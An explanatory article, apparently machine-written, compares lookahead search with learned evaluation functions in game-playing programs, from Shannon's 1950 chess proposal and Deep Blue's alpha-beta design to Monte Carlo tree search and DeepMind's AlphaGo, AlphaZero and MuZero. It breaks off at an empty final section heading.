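# When lookahead search beats a learned evaluation function

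## What are lookahead search and a local evaluation function?

A program that plays a board game can choose its move using lookahead search, a local evaluation function, or both. Lookahead search generates the positions that might follow, some number of moves ahead, and uses their values to work out the value of the current position. A local evaluation function, also called a static evaluation, is a fixed formula that scores a position using features visible now, such as how many pieces each side has, without generating later positions. A person may write the function by hand, or a program may learn it from games. Most strong programs use both methods, with the search generating positions and the function scoring them.

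### Positions, moves and values

A position is everything about the current state of a game that affects what can happen next. In chess, this includes more than the arrangement of the pieces. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) lists five items: where the pieces are, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects the right to castle), what the last move was (because one kind of pawn capture is legal only immediately afterwards), and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move (because fifty moves without either make the game a draw).

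A legal move is one that the rules allow in a position, and it leads to a new position. A game tree begins with a point for the starting position. Each legal move is a line from that point to a new one, and the tree keeps branching this way until every game has ended. One step down the tree is a ply, which Haque (2021) defines as a move by one player. Chess players often use "move" to mean a turn by each side. Shannon did too, so his "three moves deep" means six plies.

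A policy is a rule for choosing moves. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, defines it as a mapping from each position to probabilities over the available moves. The rule doesn't have to be sensible, so picking a legal move at random is also a policy. Shannon played a few games against this random policy and generally checkmated it in four or five moves.

The value of a position is the result it leads to when both sides play as well as possible. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position is won for White, won for Black, or drawn, with a value for White of +1, −1 or 0 respectively. Shannon described this as an existence theorem, which guarantees that each position has a value but gives no practical way to find it.

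### A two-ply example

Minimax computes a position's value from the values of the positions that can follow it. A position's value is the best result the player to move can guarantee against the opponent's best replies. Suppose a player has two legal moves, A and B, and a static evaluation scores positions from that player's side, with higher numbers better.

| Move | Static score right after the move | Scores after the opponent's possible replies | Minimax value |
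|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −5 or +3 | −5 |
| B | +1 | +1 or +2 | +1 |

A program that stops after its own move plays A, because +3 is higher than +1. A program that looks one ply further takes the lowest score in each row, because the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. The lowest scores are −5 for A and +1 for B, so this program plays B.

The program repeats the same step for deeper trees. It scores the positions at the bottom, then works upwards, taking the lowest score where the opponent moves and the highest where the player moves.

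### With exact values, one ply is enough

If the scores one ply deeper are right, A's static score of +3 was wrong. A correct evaluation would have scored A at −5, and the program would have chosen B without examining any replies.

In general, a program can play perfectly without deeper search if it has a function that gives the exact value of every position. It scores the position after each of its legal moves and chooses the best. A won position has, by definition, at least one move that leads to another won position, so the program finds such a move. Every reply by the opponent then leads back to a position won for the program, and this continues to the end of the game. Drawn positions work the same way. Shannon made this argument in 1950, and Schmid states that with an exact value function the size of the lookahead tree is irrelevant. A program that scores each legal move once and builds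 no deeper tree counts as searchless.

Deeper search therefore matters only because the evaluation is wrong somewhere. Applying minimax to an exact evaluation function returns the same function. If the game must end and the program scores finished games correctly, no other function has this property, because working backwards from the last ply determines every value. So any imperfect evaluation must differ somewhere from its own one-ply lookahead, as +3 differs from −5 in the table. Many of these errors are harmless because they still leave the best move ranked first.

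Search usually replaces one doubtful score with another from further down the tree. Schmid notes that larger trees improve play in practice, but that no theorem guarantees this. An early example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, whose evaluation learned from experience. Rawat (2026) recounts in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that Samuel trained it on 173,989 moves from books, after which the evaluation alone ranked the book's move first or second 64% of the time. With lookahead added, the program followed the book "a much higher fraction of the time". Agreement with a book is a loose measure of good play, but the example does compare a learned evaluation with and without search.

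In a chess endgame, a program that has only "won, drawn or lost" for each position could shuffle from one won position to another without making progress, until the opponent gets a draw under the fifty-move rule. The Syzygy tables, which cover every chess position with up to seven pieces, address this by storing both the outcome and the distance to the next capture, pawn move or mate. Programs need the distances to finish complicated endings reliably, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The exact-value argument still holds if the value is that of the full position as Shannon defined it, which includes the move counter. A shuffle that used up the fifty moves would then lead to a position worth 0, and the program would avoid it. The outcome tables leave out the counter, so programs use the distances to compensate.

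### Shannon's proposal

Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote his paper before anyone had a working chess program, and he did not build one himself. He began by ruling out perfection. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. A "dictionary" listing the right move for every position would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries. That left approximation, and he offered this evaluation as an illustration:

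f(P) = the sum, over a list of features, of weight × (White's count − Black's count)

Shannon gave the king a weight of 200, the queen 9, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, and a pawn 1. The king's weight exceeds everything else combined, so losing the king outweighs any other gain. Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are weaknesses, so each subtracts 0.5, and each legal move available to a side adds 0.1. Shannon left room for further terms. He called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates, and said that all such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity".

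Shannon held that a formula of this kind gives meaningful scores only in quiet positions, with no exchange or combination under way. When White captures Black's queen in an exchange of queens, the formula puts White nine points ahead, but Black recaptures one ply later and the lead disappears. One could add terms to the formula to allow for captures in progress, but Shannon thought it better to play the captures out and score the resulting position. In his appendix he wrote that the evaluation should cover advantages that last longer than the search can reach, such as pawn structure, and that the search should handle forks, discovered checks and other tactical blows. He made this division by hand, using a chess player's judgement of what a formula can represent.

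Shannon described two designs for the search. A type A program examines every line to a fixed depth and then applies minimax. He expected it to be slow, because searching three moves deep for each side takes about a billion evaluations, or over 16 minutes per move at a microsecond each. He expected it to be weak because it stops at exactly that depth even if a king is in check. A type B program is selective. It follows a line until the position is quiet, for at least two moves and at most about ten, and uses a second function to decide which moves to examine. That function gives checks and captures high priority and applies a stricter standard as the line gets longer. Shannon modeled this design on human experts. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master chose a move after considering 44 positions.

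Shannon warned that type B's filter could discard a winning move that looks bad, such as a sacrifice. Early programmers still preferred type B. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, type A programs overtook it in the 1970s, once they had enough processing power and more efficient algorithms, and most programs today are closer to type A with some selectivity. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched a huge number of positions but explored some lines more deeply than others. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest early Go programs, is selective in another way, building its tree through repeated simulations.

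### Compiling search into a function

Compiling search means doing it in advance and storing the results in a fixed function or table, so that choosing a move needs no search. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) does this for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into columns to line up four. The program generated every reachable position ply by ply, from the empty board to the full one, and then worked backwards. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost one, drawn if the best available move leads to a draw, and otherwise lost. This took 47 hours on a single processor core. The resulting table gives the outcome of all 4.5 trillion positions in 89.6 gigabytes, or about a sixth of a bit per position.

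The table does not record how many plies a win takes, so Böck kept a search to work that out. From the empty board, the search took 9.2 seconds with the table and 128 seconds without it to confirm that the first player wins in 41 plies by starting in the centre. Partial compilation of this sort is common, so the choice between search and an evaluation function is often a choice of how much of each to use.

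Whether search can be compiled away is really three separate questions, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

For any finite game with no chance and no hidden information, there is a function that allows perfect play without search, because the value of a position depends only on the position. Shannon's dictionary, which lists the correct move for every chess position, is an example, though nobody could build it.

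The function must be much larger for some games than for others. For Nim, where players take matches from piles, Shannon cites a rule that fits in a sentence. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move is in a losing position when every column contains an even number of ones. For Connect Four, the best-known complete table fills a large part of a laptop's disk. That figure is only an upper limit, because size depends on how the information is encoded. Böck's program ran out of memory with the standard board encoding but succeeded with a more compact one. A small formula could exist even when the known table is large. Ruling one out requires a proof, and such proofs are hard to find.

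A network may be large enough to represent a good evaluation function but fail to learn it from its training examples. Shannon considered a program that would adjust its own coefficients according to the results of its games, but judged the methods known to him not very practical. If a network plays well without search, we know that a function of its size is enough for that standard of play and that training can find it. When a network plays badly, we can't tell from its games alone whether it is too small or badly trained.

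In Connect Four a researcher can check a network against the table. In full chess no such table is available, so researchers mostly let programs play and report a rating. The usual scale is Elo, on which the difference between two players predicts their score, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. The regulations of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), give the expected score of the higher-rated player:

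| Rating difference | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.92 |

A score of 0.64 over a hundred games could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the scale itself is, in FIDE's word, "arbitrary". A rating of 2,800 earned against people may not represent the same strength as 2,800 earned against other programs, because each is relative to its own pool of opponents. Even within one pool, rating differences predict scores only approximately. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, reports that results from 53,305 tournaments between 2010 and 2014 did not follow FIDE's table. FIDE compressed its rating list in March 2024, so human ratings from before and after that date are not on quite the same scale.

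## How did Deep Blue combine search with a hand-made evaluation?

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, combined minimax search with a hand-made evaluation, as Shannon had proposed. By then programmers had partly addressed the two weaknesses Shannon had foreseen in type A programs, which were slow and stopped at a fixed depth. Alpha-beta pruning let programs skip most of the tree without changing the result. Quiescence search and singular extensions let them search deeper in positions where static scores tend to be unreliable.

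### Alpha-beta pruning

Plain minimax scores every leaf, or position at the bottom of the tree. Alpha-beta pruning finds the same best move without scoring most of them. Suppose a program can play P, Q or R, and the opponent has three replies to each. The scores are from the program's point of view.

| Move | Scores after the replies, in the order searched | Minimax value | Replies that alpha-beta scores |
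|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2, +6, +4 | +2 | all three |
| Q | −1, +3, +8 | −1 | the first |
| R | +5, +1, +7 | +1 | the first two |

The program starts with P and scores all three replies. The opponent would choose the first, so P guarantees +2. The first reply to Q scores −1. The opponent can always choose that reply, so Q is worth −1 at most, and the program drops it without looking at the other two. The first reply to R scores +5, but the opponent may have a better one, so the program checks the second. That reply scores +1, which is below +2, so the program drops R as well. It chooses P after scoring six of the nine leaves.

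The order in which the program tries moves affects how many leaves it has to score. If it tries them in the order Q, R, P, each move turns out better than the last, and it has to score all nine leaves. If it starts with P and tries the +1 reply first when it gets to R, it has to score only five.

In deeper trees, the program keeps track of two numbers. Alpha is the score it can already guarantee through another line, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. The program stops examining a position once it knows the position is worth alpha or less, or beta or more, because one of the players has an alternative at least as good. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes this in terms of refutations. If a move lets the opponent take the queen, the program needs to find only that capture, but it must then check all its own replies in case one of them wins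 enough back.

This reasoning also gives the fewest leaves that any move ordering can achieve. To prove that a position is worth at least its true value, the program needs one good move at each of its own turns but must consider every reply at the opponent's turns. With 35 moves per position and 8 plies, four plies branch 35 ways and four don't branch, which makes 35<sup>4</sup> leaves, or about 1.5 million. Proving that the position is worth no more than that value takes one good reply at each of the opponent's turns and every move at the program's own, which makes another 1.5 million. The two sets share only the leaf at the end of the line where both sides play best, so the minimum is 2 × 35<sup>4</sup> − 1, or about 3 million leaves. Full minimax scores 35<sup>8</sup>, or about 2.25 trillion.

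A perfectly ordered search thus goes about twice as deep for the same work. Perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves in advance, so programs guess, often by trying captures first or by reusing the results of a shallower search. Deep Blue's chips had a circuit that generated captures of the most valuable piece by the least valuable attacker. A bad guess slows the search but can't change the answer, as Shannon's type B filter could.

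### The machine

Hsu began the project in 1985 as a student at Carnegie Mellon University, and it moved to IBM in 1989. Deep Blue's predecessors were ChipTest and Deep Thought. In 1988, Deep Thought became the first machine to play at grandmaster level. The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chips built only for chess. Each of the 480 chips could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Keeping them all busy was difficult, and Hsu gives a sustained speed of 200 million positions a second, about a fifth of the theoretical peak. The 2002 paper *Deep Blue*, by Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, gives an average of 126 million during the 1997 match.

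In a 12-ply search, one processor handled the first four plies, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips handled the last four. Each block of four plies multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. With about 35 legal moves per position, that is close to alpha-beta's best case of 35<sup>2</sup>, or 1,225, while full minimax would multiply the number by 1.5 million. The processors handled fewer than 1% of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the depth, so the team could write elaborate software rules for which lines to search further with almost no loss of speed.

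The evaluation function was built into each chip's circuitry and had a fast part and a slow part. The fast part took one clock cycle and covered the terms that matter most, such as which pieces stood on which squares and whether a pawn could outrun the enemy king and become a queen. The slow part took 11 cycles and scanned the board one column at a time for subtler features, including pins, pawn structure and king safety. If a king had not castled, the chip computed three safety scores, one for castling on each side and one for staying in the centre, and combined them using weights that depended partly on how easy castling was. An ordinary computer of the time would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do the work a chip did on one position.

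The chips could usually skip the slow evaluation because alpha-beta search doesn't need an exact score for a position that is clearly too bad or too good to matter. Such positions are common because the search tries every legal move, including many terrible ones. Hsu estimates that in 60% to 90% of positions in a 12-ply search, one side is ahead by more than a pawn beyond the program's expected score. If a side has lost its queen for nothing, for example, no adjustment for pawn structure will bring the score back to level. At realistic depths, about 15% of positions needed the slow evaluation.

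Campbell, Hoane and Hsu count over 8,000 features in Deep Blue's 1997 evaluation function, up from about 6,400 the year before, and they set most of the weights by hand. The team could adjust the weights in software and changed some of them between games of the match. A decade earlier, the Deep Thought team had tried fitting weights automatically so that the program would agree with the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. They found that agreeing with grandmasters more often did not necessarily make the program play better.

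Deep Blue also used stored knowledge to reduce the need for search in the opening and endgame. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. Outside the book, Deep Blue used statistics from 700,000 games to give a bonus to moves that strong players had favoured. Its endgame tables covered every position with five or fewer pieces, but they mattered little against Kasparov because only one game came close to needing them.

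### The horizon effect

A search that stops at a fixed depth scores its leaves as though nothing further could happen. The program may then make a harmful move just to delay a bad outcome beyond that depth. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973), he attributed it to an interaction between the static evaluation and the rules for ending the search.

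*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) describes an extreme case from the early 1980s. Black is about to lose a rook to a bishop but has enough pawns to win easily without it. Many programs of the time tried to save the rook by putting a pawn in the bishop's path, and did so again after each capture until they had lost four pawns. Each sacrifice delayed the loss of the rook by two plies, which pushed it beyond the search depth, and the programs scored losing a pawn as better than losing a rook. After the fourth capture, the position was a draw. A modern program finds within a second or two that Black can force checkmate by giving up the rook.

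Berliner also described a positive version, in which a program acts on an advantage too early. In one of his endgames, White can reposition a bishop and then force a pawn through to become a queen, and Black can't prevent it. This plan takes longer than the three plies the program searches, so the program pushes the pawn at once, and Black gives up a knight to stop it. White is still ahead but must now checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is very difficult.

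These mistakes are worse than random evaluation errors would be. Minimax chooses the line with the highest score it can guarantee, so if a delaying move makes the evaluation wrong in the program's favour, the program tends to choose that move because of the error. Searching deeper helps with any given position, but the same problem then occurs in other positions further out. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, discusses a remedy from Richard Greenblatt's program of the 1960s, which checked its preferred line two plies further before accepting it. This check exposed threats that needed one more move, but not those that needed two.

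### Quiescence search

Shannon wanted to evaluate only quiet positions, and programs usually do this with quiescence search. When the main search reaches its depth limit, the player to move can either accept the static score or try a capture. After a capture, the opponent has the same choice, and this continues until one side accepts the score or runs out of captures. The program then applies minimax to the results.

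Suppose the static score at the limit is 0, and White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. A search that stopped just after the capture would score the position at +1. Quiescence search also considers the recapture, in which Black takes the queen and the score falls to −8. White does better by not taking the pawn, so the position keeps its score of 0.

Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that searched four plies deeper. He says quiescence search usually makes a program examine two to four times as many positions, while four extra plies can multiply the number by a thousand. On those figures, quiescence search can achieve the same result while examining far fewer positions. Most of its benefit comes from searching very narrowly in positions where the evaluation function is known to be unreliable. Programs typically spend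 at least half their time on quiescence search.

Captures are not the only events that upset a static score, however. Berliner's best-known example has a white bishop on the square a4, under attack from a black pawn. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black advances a second pawn to c4 and traps it. White will lose the bishop in any case. A program that searches three plies and then plays out captures sees this after the direct retreat, so it looks for something else, and finds a pawn advance that attacks a black knight:

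1. White advances the pawn. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, which is fine for White.
2. Black takes the pawn instead.
3. White retreats the bishop to b3, and the main search ends.

Black's next move is the pawn advance to c4, but the quiescence search never generates it because it isn't a capture. The program finds no way for Black to win the bishop, so it evaluates the position as if giving up a pawn had saved the bishop. On its next turn the threat is still there, and the program may give up a rook for a bishop to put it off again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

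Deep Blue's quiescence search included captures and, under certain conditions, checks and escapes from check. It could still miss a quiet move that traps a piece, because such a move is neither a capture nor a check. Programmers have to leave out some kinds of threat, because a quiescence search that included them all would be as large as the main search.

### Singular extensions

With singular extensions, the main search goes deeper than usual on a move that is much better than all the alternatives, because the player has little real choice there. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) introduced the method in ChipTest. The method requires no list of forcing moves or other chess knowledge, since the program recognises a forced move from the scores alone.

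The program must search the alternatives to find out whether they are much worse than the best move. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a way of checking that takes little computation. Suppose the best move so far scores +0.5 and the programmer has set a margin of one pawn. The program searches every other move to a reduced depth and checks only whether any of them reaches −0.5. If none does, the best move is singular, and the program searches it again to a greater depth.

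In Berliner's position, the retreat to b3 seems to save the bishop, and almost every other move plainly loses it. A program with singular extensions would therefore probably search past the retreat and could find the pawn advance that traps the bishop. The extensions add little computation because forced lines have few branches. During the 1997 match, Deep Blue's software searched forcing lines to about 40 plies and lines without extensions to about 12.

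ChipTest won the North American computer championship in 1987, and many people attributed the win to its speed. Anantharaman and colleagues argued that the extensions were the major factor. They were judging their own invention, though they had reason to be proud of the speed too. Deep Blue did not use the method throughout its search. Its chips, which searched the last few plies, had only simple extensions, because Hsu thought that building in the full set was too risky in the time available. He mentions some experimental evidence that the full set would have made the machine significantly stronger.

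### Speed and chess knowledge

Before Deep Blue, a Bell Laboratories machine called Belle, which relied on fast search, beat the selective program Chaos in a playoff for the 1980 world computer championship. *Computer Chess and Search*, a survey by the computer scientist Tony Marsland, describes this win as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge.

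Human opponents were a harder test, because they could study a program's mistakes and steer games towards them. In 1984 David Levy, an international master, beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0, although Hsu considers them comparable in strength. The first version of Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games in 1996, then lost the last two. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu writes. For the rematch, he prioritized increasing the amount of adjustable chess knowledge on the chip over making the chip faster. The team estimated that more work on the software could make the system two to four times faster, but spent the time on chess knowledge instead.

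Hsu did not think knowledge could replace search speed. His slides from a 1998 talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, describe speed as apparently a necessary condition. Fotland (1998), who was in the audience, reports in *Deep Blue chip talk* that Hsu thought beating Kasparov took about 13 plies of "normalized" depth and that an earlier prototype had reached 11.

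Deep Blue won the 1997 match by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The players were level before the final game, so Kasparov would have won the match by the same score if he had won that game. Hsu calculates a performance rating of about 2875 for Deep Blue, against Kasparov's 2815, but says six games are too few to take the figure seriously. The improvement on 1996 also doesn't show how much search and evaluation each contributed, because between the matches the team redesigned the evaluation, increased the number of chips from 216 to 480 and made each chip faster.

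A more informative comparison came in early 1997, partly by accident, when a hardware bug and a reduced clock rate left a single chip running at 7% to 14% of its normal speed. That made it roughly as fast as the fastest commercial program on a PC. The team played it against two of the top commercial programs, and it won all ten games. Hsu concluded, with about 95% confidence, that it was at least 200 rating points stronger. This is about right, since a player with exactly that advantage would average 0.76 points per game and, even with no draws, would win ten in a row only about 6% of the time.

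Speed can't account for that result, so the advantage must have come from how the chip used the positions it searched. The evaluation is the obvious explanation, since Hsu found serious positional weaknesses in the commercial programs. But the programs may also have differed in their quiescence search and extensions, and the test did not vary these factors separately. Hsu's systems scored 95% over 40 games, some played with several chips, which corresponds to a rating advantage of 300 to 500 points. He warned that this had no bearing on real playing strength, because his chips kept exploiting the same weaknesses.

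Deep Blue Jr., a version that ran on a single workstation, scored better than three to one against the grandmasters who worked on the project. From this, Hsu estimates its rating at over 2700, which would place it among the top ten players in the world. So a small part of the full machine was enough for elite play, at least against those opponents, though it still searched millions of positions a second.

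The evaluation never chose moves without search in these games, and we would learn little about evaluation functions in general from such a test. Hsu designed this one to score positions at the end of a long search, after the captures had run out, and it had to fit on a chip alongside the search circuits. The search could handle tactics, as Shannon had recommended. The match therefore doesn't rule out that a different function, perhaps a much larger one learned from examples, could play as well as Deep Blue without search. Today's Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has replaced its hand-made evaluation with a small neural network, but it still searches.

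## How does Monte Carlo tree search work, and what do neural networks add?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) estimates how good a position is by playing many games from it to the end, and uses the results to decide which moves to explore further. In Go, it replaced both parts of Deep Blue's design, a fast alpha-beta search with a hand-made evaluation at the leaves, which never produced a strong Go program. From 2015, programs added neural networks, which gave better estimates than random games and directed the search towards likely moves.

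### Why alpha-beta failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more territory at the end wins. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012), Go has about 200 legal moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and a game lasts around 300 turns, compared with 57. With 200 moves per position, an alpha-beta search to 8 plies scores about 3.2 billion leaves even with perfect move ordering, roughly a thousand times as many as in chess.

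Go programmers lacked a usable static evaluation, which was a problem as well as the number of moves. On a 9 by 9 board, Go has about as many legal moves per position as chess and fewer possible positions. Chess methods still could not produce a program that beat experienced players, as Coulom noted in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006). Counting material works well in chess, but in Go a player often gains a lead in territory by accepting a worse strategic position, and a stone placed early can affect the result hundreds of moves later. According to Gelly and colleagues, the best evaluation formulas judged positions at beginner level. Quiescence search didn't solve this, because most Go positions are unsettled even when no capture is available.

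### Playing the game out

A finished game of Go is easy to score. Monte Carlo evaluation therefore estimates the value of a position by playing random moves for both sides until the game ends, repeating this many times, and averaging the results. The simplest version requires no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

Random games are very bad Go, but their average result helps separate positions where most continuations win from positions where only one precise line does. The randomness is also useful. Gelly and colleagues consider a deterministic policy that picks the right move in 90% of positions. It always plays the same game from a given position, so its mistakes never average out. A stronger but more predictable policy for the simulated games can therefore make the whole program weaker.

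However, averaging can overrate a move that loses to a single reply. Suppose move A wins against nine of the opponent's ten replies and loses to the tenth, while move B wins 60% of random games whatever the reply. The averages are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so the program plays A and loses to a competent opponent, who finds the tenth reply. Playing more random games makes the estimate of 0.9 more precise but doesn't lower it.

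### Selection, expansion, simulation and backup

MCTS corrects this by storing results in a tree and using them to choose moves in later simulations. The tree starts with only the current position, and each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: the program follows moves through the tree, at each position choosing the move with the highest score under a rule that favours moves with good results and moves it has rarely tried.
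2. Expansion: when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. Simulation: it plays the rest of the game at random.
4. Backup: it goes back along the path it took through the tree, adding one visit and the result of the game to the totals for each move.

In the example, the tenth reply to A soon has the best record for the opponent. The program then selects that reply more and more often on the opponent's turn, and A's average falls from 0.9 towards its minimax value of 0, even though the program never computes a minimum. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits, since a high average from a few games may be luck.

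To measure how much luck matters, Coulom compared his program Crazy Stone's estimates of the final score on a 9 by 9 board, which has 81 points, with those from searches twice as long. After 128 simulations, the average result was typically off by about 6 points. The value of the best-looking move was off by about 42 and nearly always too high, because when many moves have few games each, the move with the highest value is usually the luckiest. After 262,144 simulations, the average was off by 1.9 points and the best-looking move's value by 1.5. Crazy Stone therefore used a mixture that shifted from the average towards the best-looking move's value as simulations accumulated.

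Crazy Stone won a six-round tournament against other Go programs, though Coulom thought luck was probably a main factor. In longer matches against GNU Go, a conventional program, it won 25% of games with four minutes per game and 36% with sixteen. Its search was weak at tactics, and it usually lost because of long tactical sequences that GNU Go handled easily. It won by judging the whole board better. Its random games did the job Shannon had given the evaluation function, which was to judge lasting advantages.

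### The UCT formula

The selection rule faces the same problem as a gambler with several slot machines, who must choose between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out better. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), treated every position in the tree as a separate problem of this kind. Their method is called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. It selects the move with the highest value of

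W/n + C × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of simulations that played the move from this position, W is the number of those that the player won, N is the number of simulations that passed through the position, and C is a constant. The first term is the win rate, and the second is a bonus that is larger for moves the program has rarely tried. With N = 100 and C = 1, a move played in 80 simulations gets a bonus of 0.24, and a move played in 4 gets 1.07.

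Because ln N keeps growing, the bonus of a neglected move slowly rises until the program tries it again. UCT therefore never discards a move for good, whereas Shannon's type B filter could. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong move tends to zero as the number of simulations grows. In their tests on artificial game trees, plain Monte Carlo evaluation kept choosing wrong moves at a significant rate however long it ran, while UCT found the right move after examining about as many leaves as alpha-beta. For a game with B moves per position and D plies, that number grew roughly as B<sup>D/2</sup>, the same rate as alpha-beta's best case.

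Gelly and colleagues warn that convergence can take a very long time. In a real Go search, most positions in the tree get only a few visits, so a program can still fall into a trap, where a single precise reply refutes a move that looks good on average.

Even so, MCTS greatly improved Go programs. On the KGS Go server, the best conventional programs had ranked at 6 kyu, an intermediate amateur grade. A few years later the MCTS program Zen reached 4 dan, which put it in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. In 2010 it beat a professional on the full board with a six-stone head start. Progress with random simulations then stalled below professional strength, according to Rawat.

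### What the networks replace

A policy network gives each legal move a probability, which narrows the search by directing it to likely moves first. A value network shortens the search by predicting the outcome from a position, so the program can score a new position without playing the game to the end.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) measured the first effect in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. With 10,000 simulations per move on both sides, MCTS guided by a policy network won 97% of its games against plain MCTS. The network made the search about twice as slow, but plain MCTS with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original version. The network therefore improved play far more than using the same extra time for more simulations.

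DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the following selection rule in its programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value from simulations that played the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits to all moves from the position, and c is a constant. Suppose N = 100 and c = 1.5, and the search is comparing two of the available moves:

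| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.6 | 80 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.1 | 4 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 0.30 | 0.80 |

The next simulation tries the second move, although the first has a better average and a higher probability. If the second move's average stays at 0.50, it gets five visits in a row before the first move's score is higher again. If the average rises during those visits, the search stays with the second move longer.

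UCT gives an untried move an unlimited bonus, but here the network's probability for the move limits that bonus. AlphaGo Zero sets Q to 0 for a move it hasn't tried. If that move has a probability of 0.001 and the leading move averages 0.55, the search first visits the untried move only after about 134,000 simulations. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training. The network lets the search concentrate on a few moves, but it can also cause the search to miss a good one.

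AlphaZero averages the values of positions in its search, whereas alpha-beta takes minimums and maximums. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, suggest that averaging suits neural networks better. A network makes some large errors, and minimax carries the largest ones up to the current position, while averaging over many positions lets errors cancel. They didn't test this explanation separately. The effect can't be decisive, because Stockfish has since combined alpha-beta with a neural network very successfully.

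### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's programs relied less and less on human knowledge:

| Program | What it learned | What its designers gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | A policy network, from human games and then self-play, and a value network, from self-play | The rules, human games, hand-made features, and a policy for fast simulated games |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | One network for both policy and value, from self-play alone | The rules and the symmetries of the Go board |
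| AlphaZero (2017) | A separate network for each of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), from self-play alone | The rules of each game |
| MuZero (2019) | Policy, value, and a model for predicting what follows each action | Observations, possible actions and results, but no rules for use in the search |

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016, the latter by 4–1. It scored positions by combining its value network with fast simulated games. AlphaGo Zero did without these simulated games and did not train on human games. DeepMind (2017) describes it as starting from completely random play and becoming "its own teacher".

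After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017). It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and are among the first things human players learn.

The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional players' moves more accurately than the self-taught network (54% against 49%), but the self-taught program was much stronger. The Deep Thought team had seen a similar mismatch in chess.

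AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess, shogi and Go, without the board symmetries. In chess it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a difference of about 100 rating points. It searched 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, but evaluating each position with a large network took far more arithmetic, so these counts don't measure the difference in computation. AlphaZero played on four of Google's specialised chips, after training on games generated with 5,000 of them, while Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads. Other groups built their own versions of AlphaGo Zero, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) calls KataGo the best open-source Go program of its time.

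All these programs used the rules to work out which position follows each move in the search. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learned a substitute for the rules. It turns what it observes into a hidden state, a set of numbers inside the network. For each move it considers, it computes a new hidden state and predicts the policy and value from it. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as it leads to accurate predictions. MuZero remained superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and the same method worked on Atari video games, where the program has no rules to search with.

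### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

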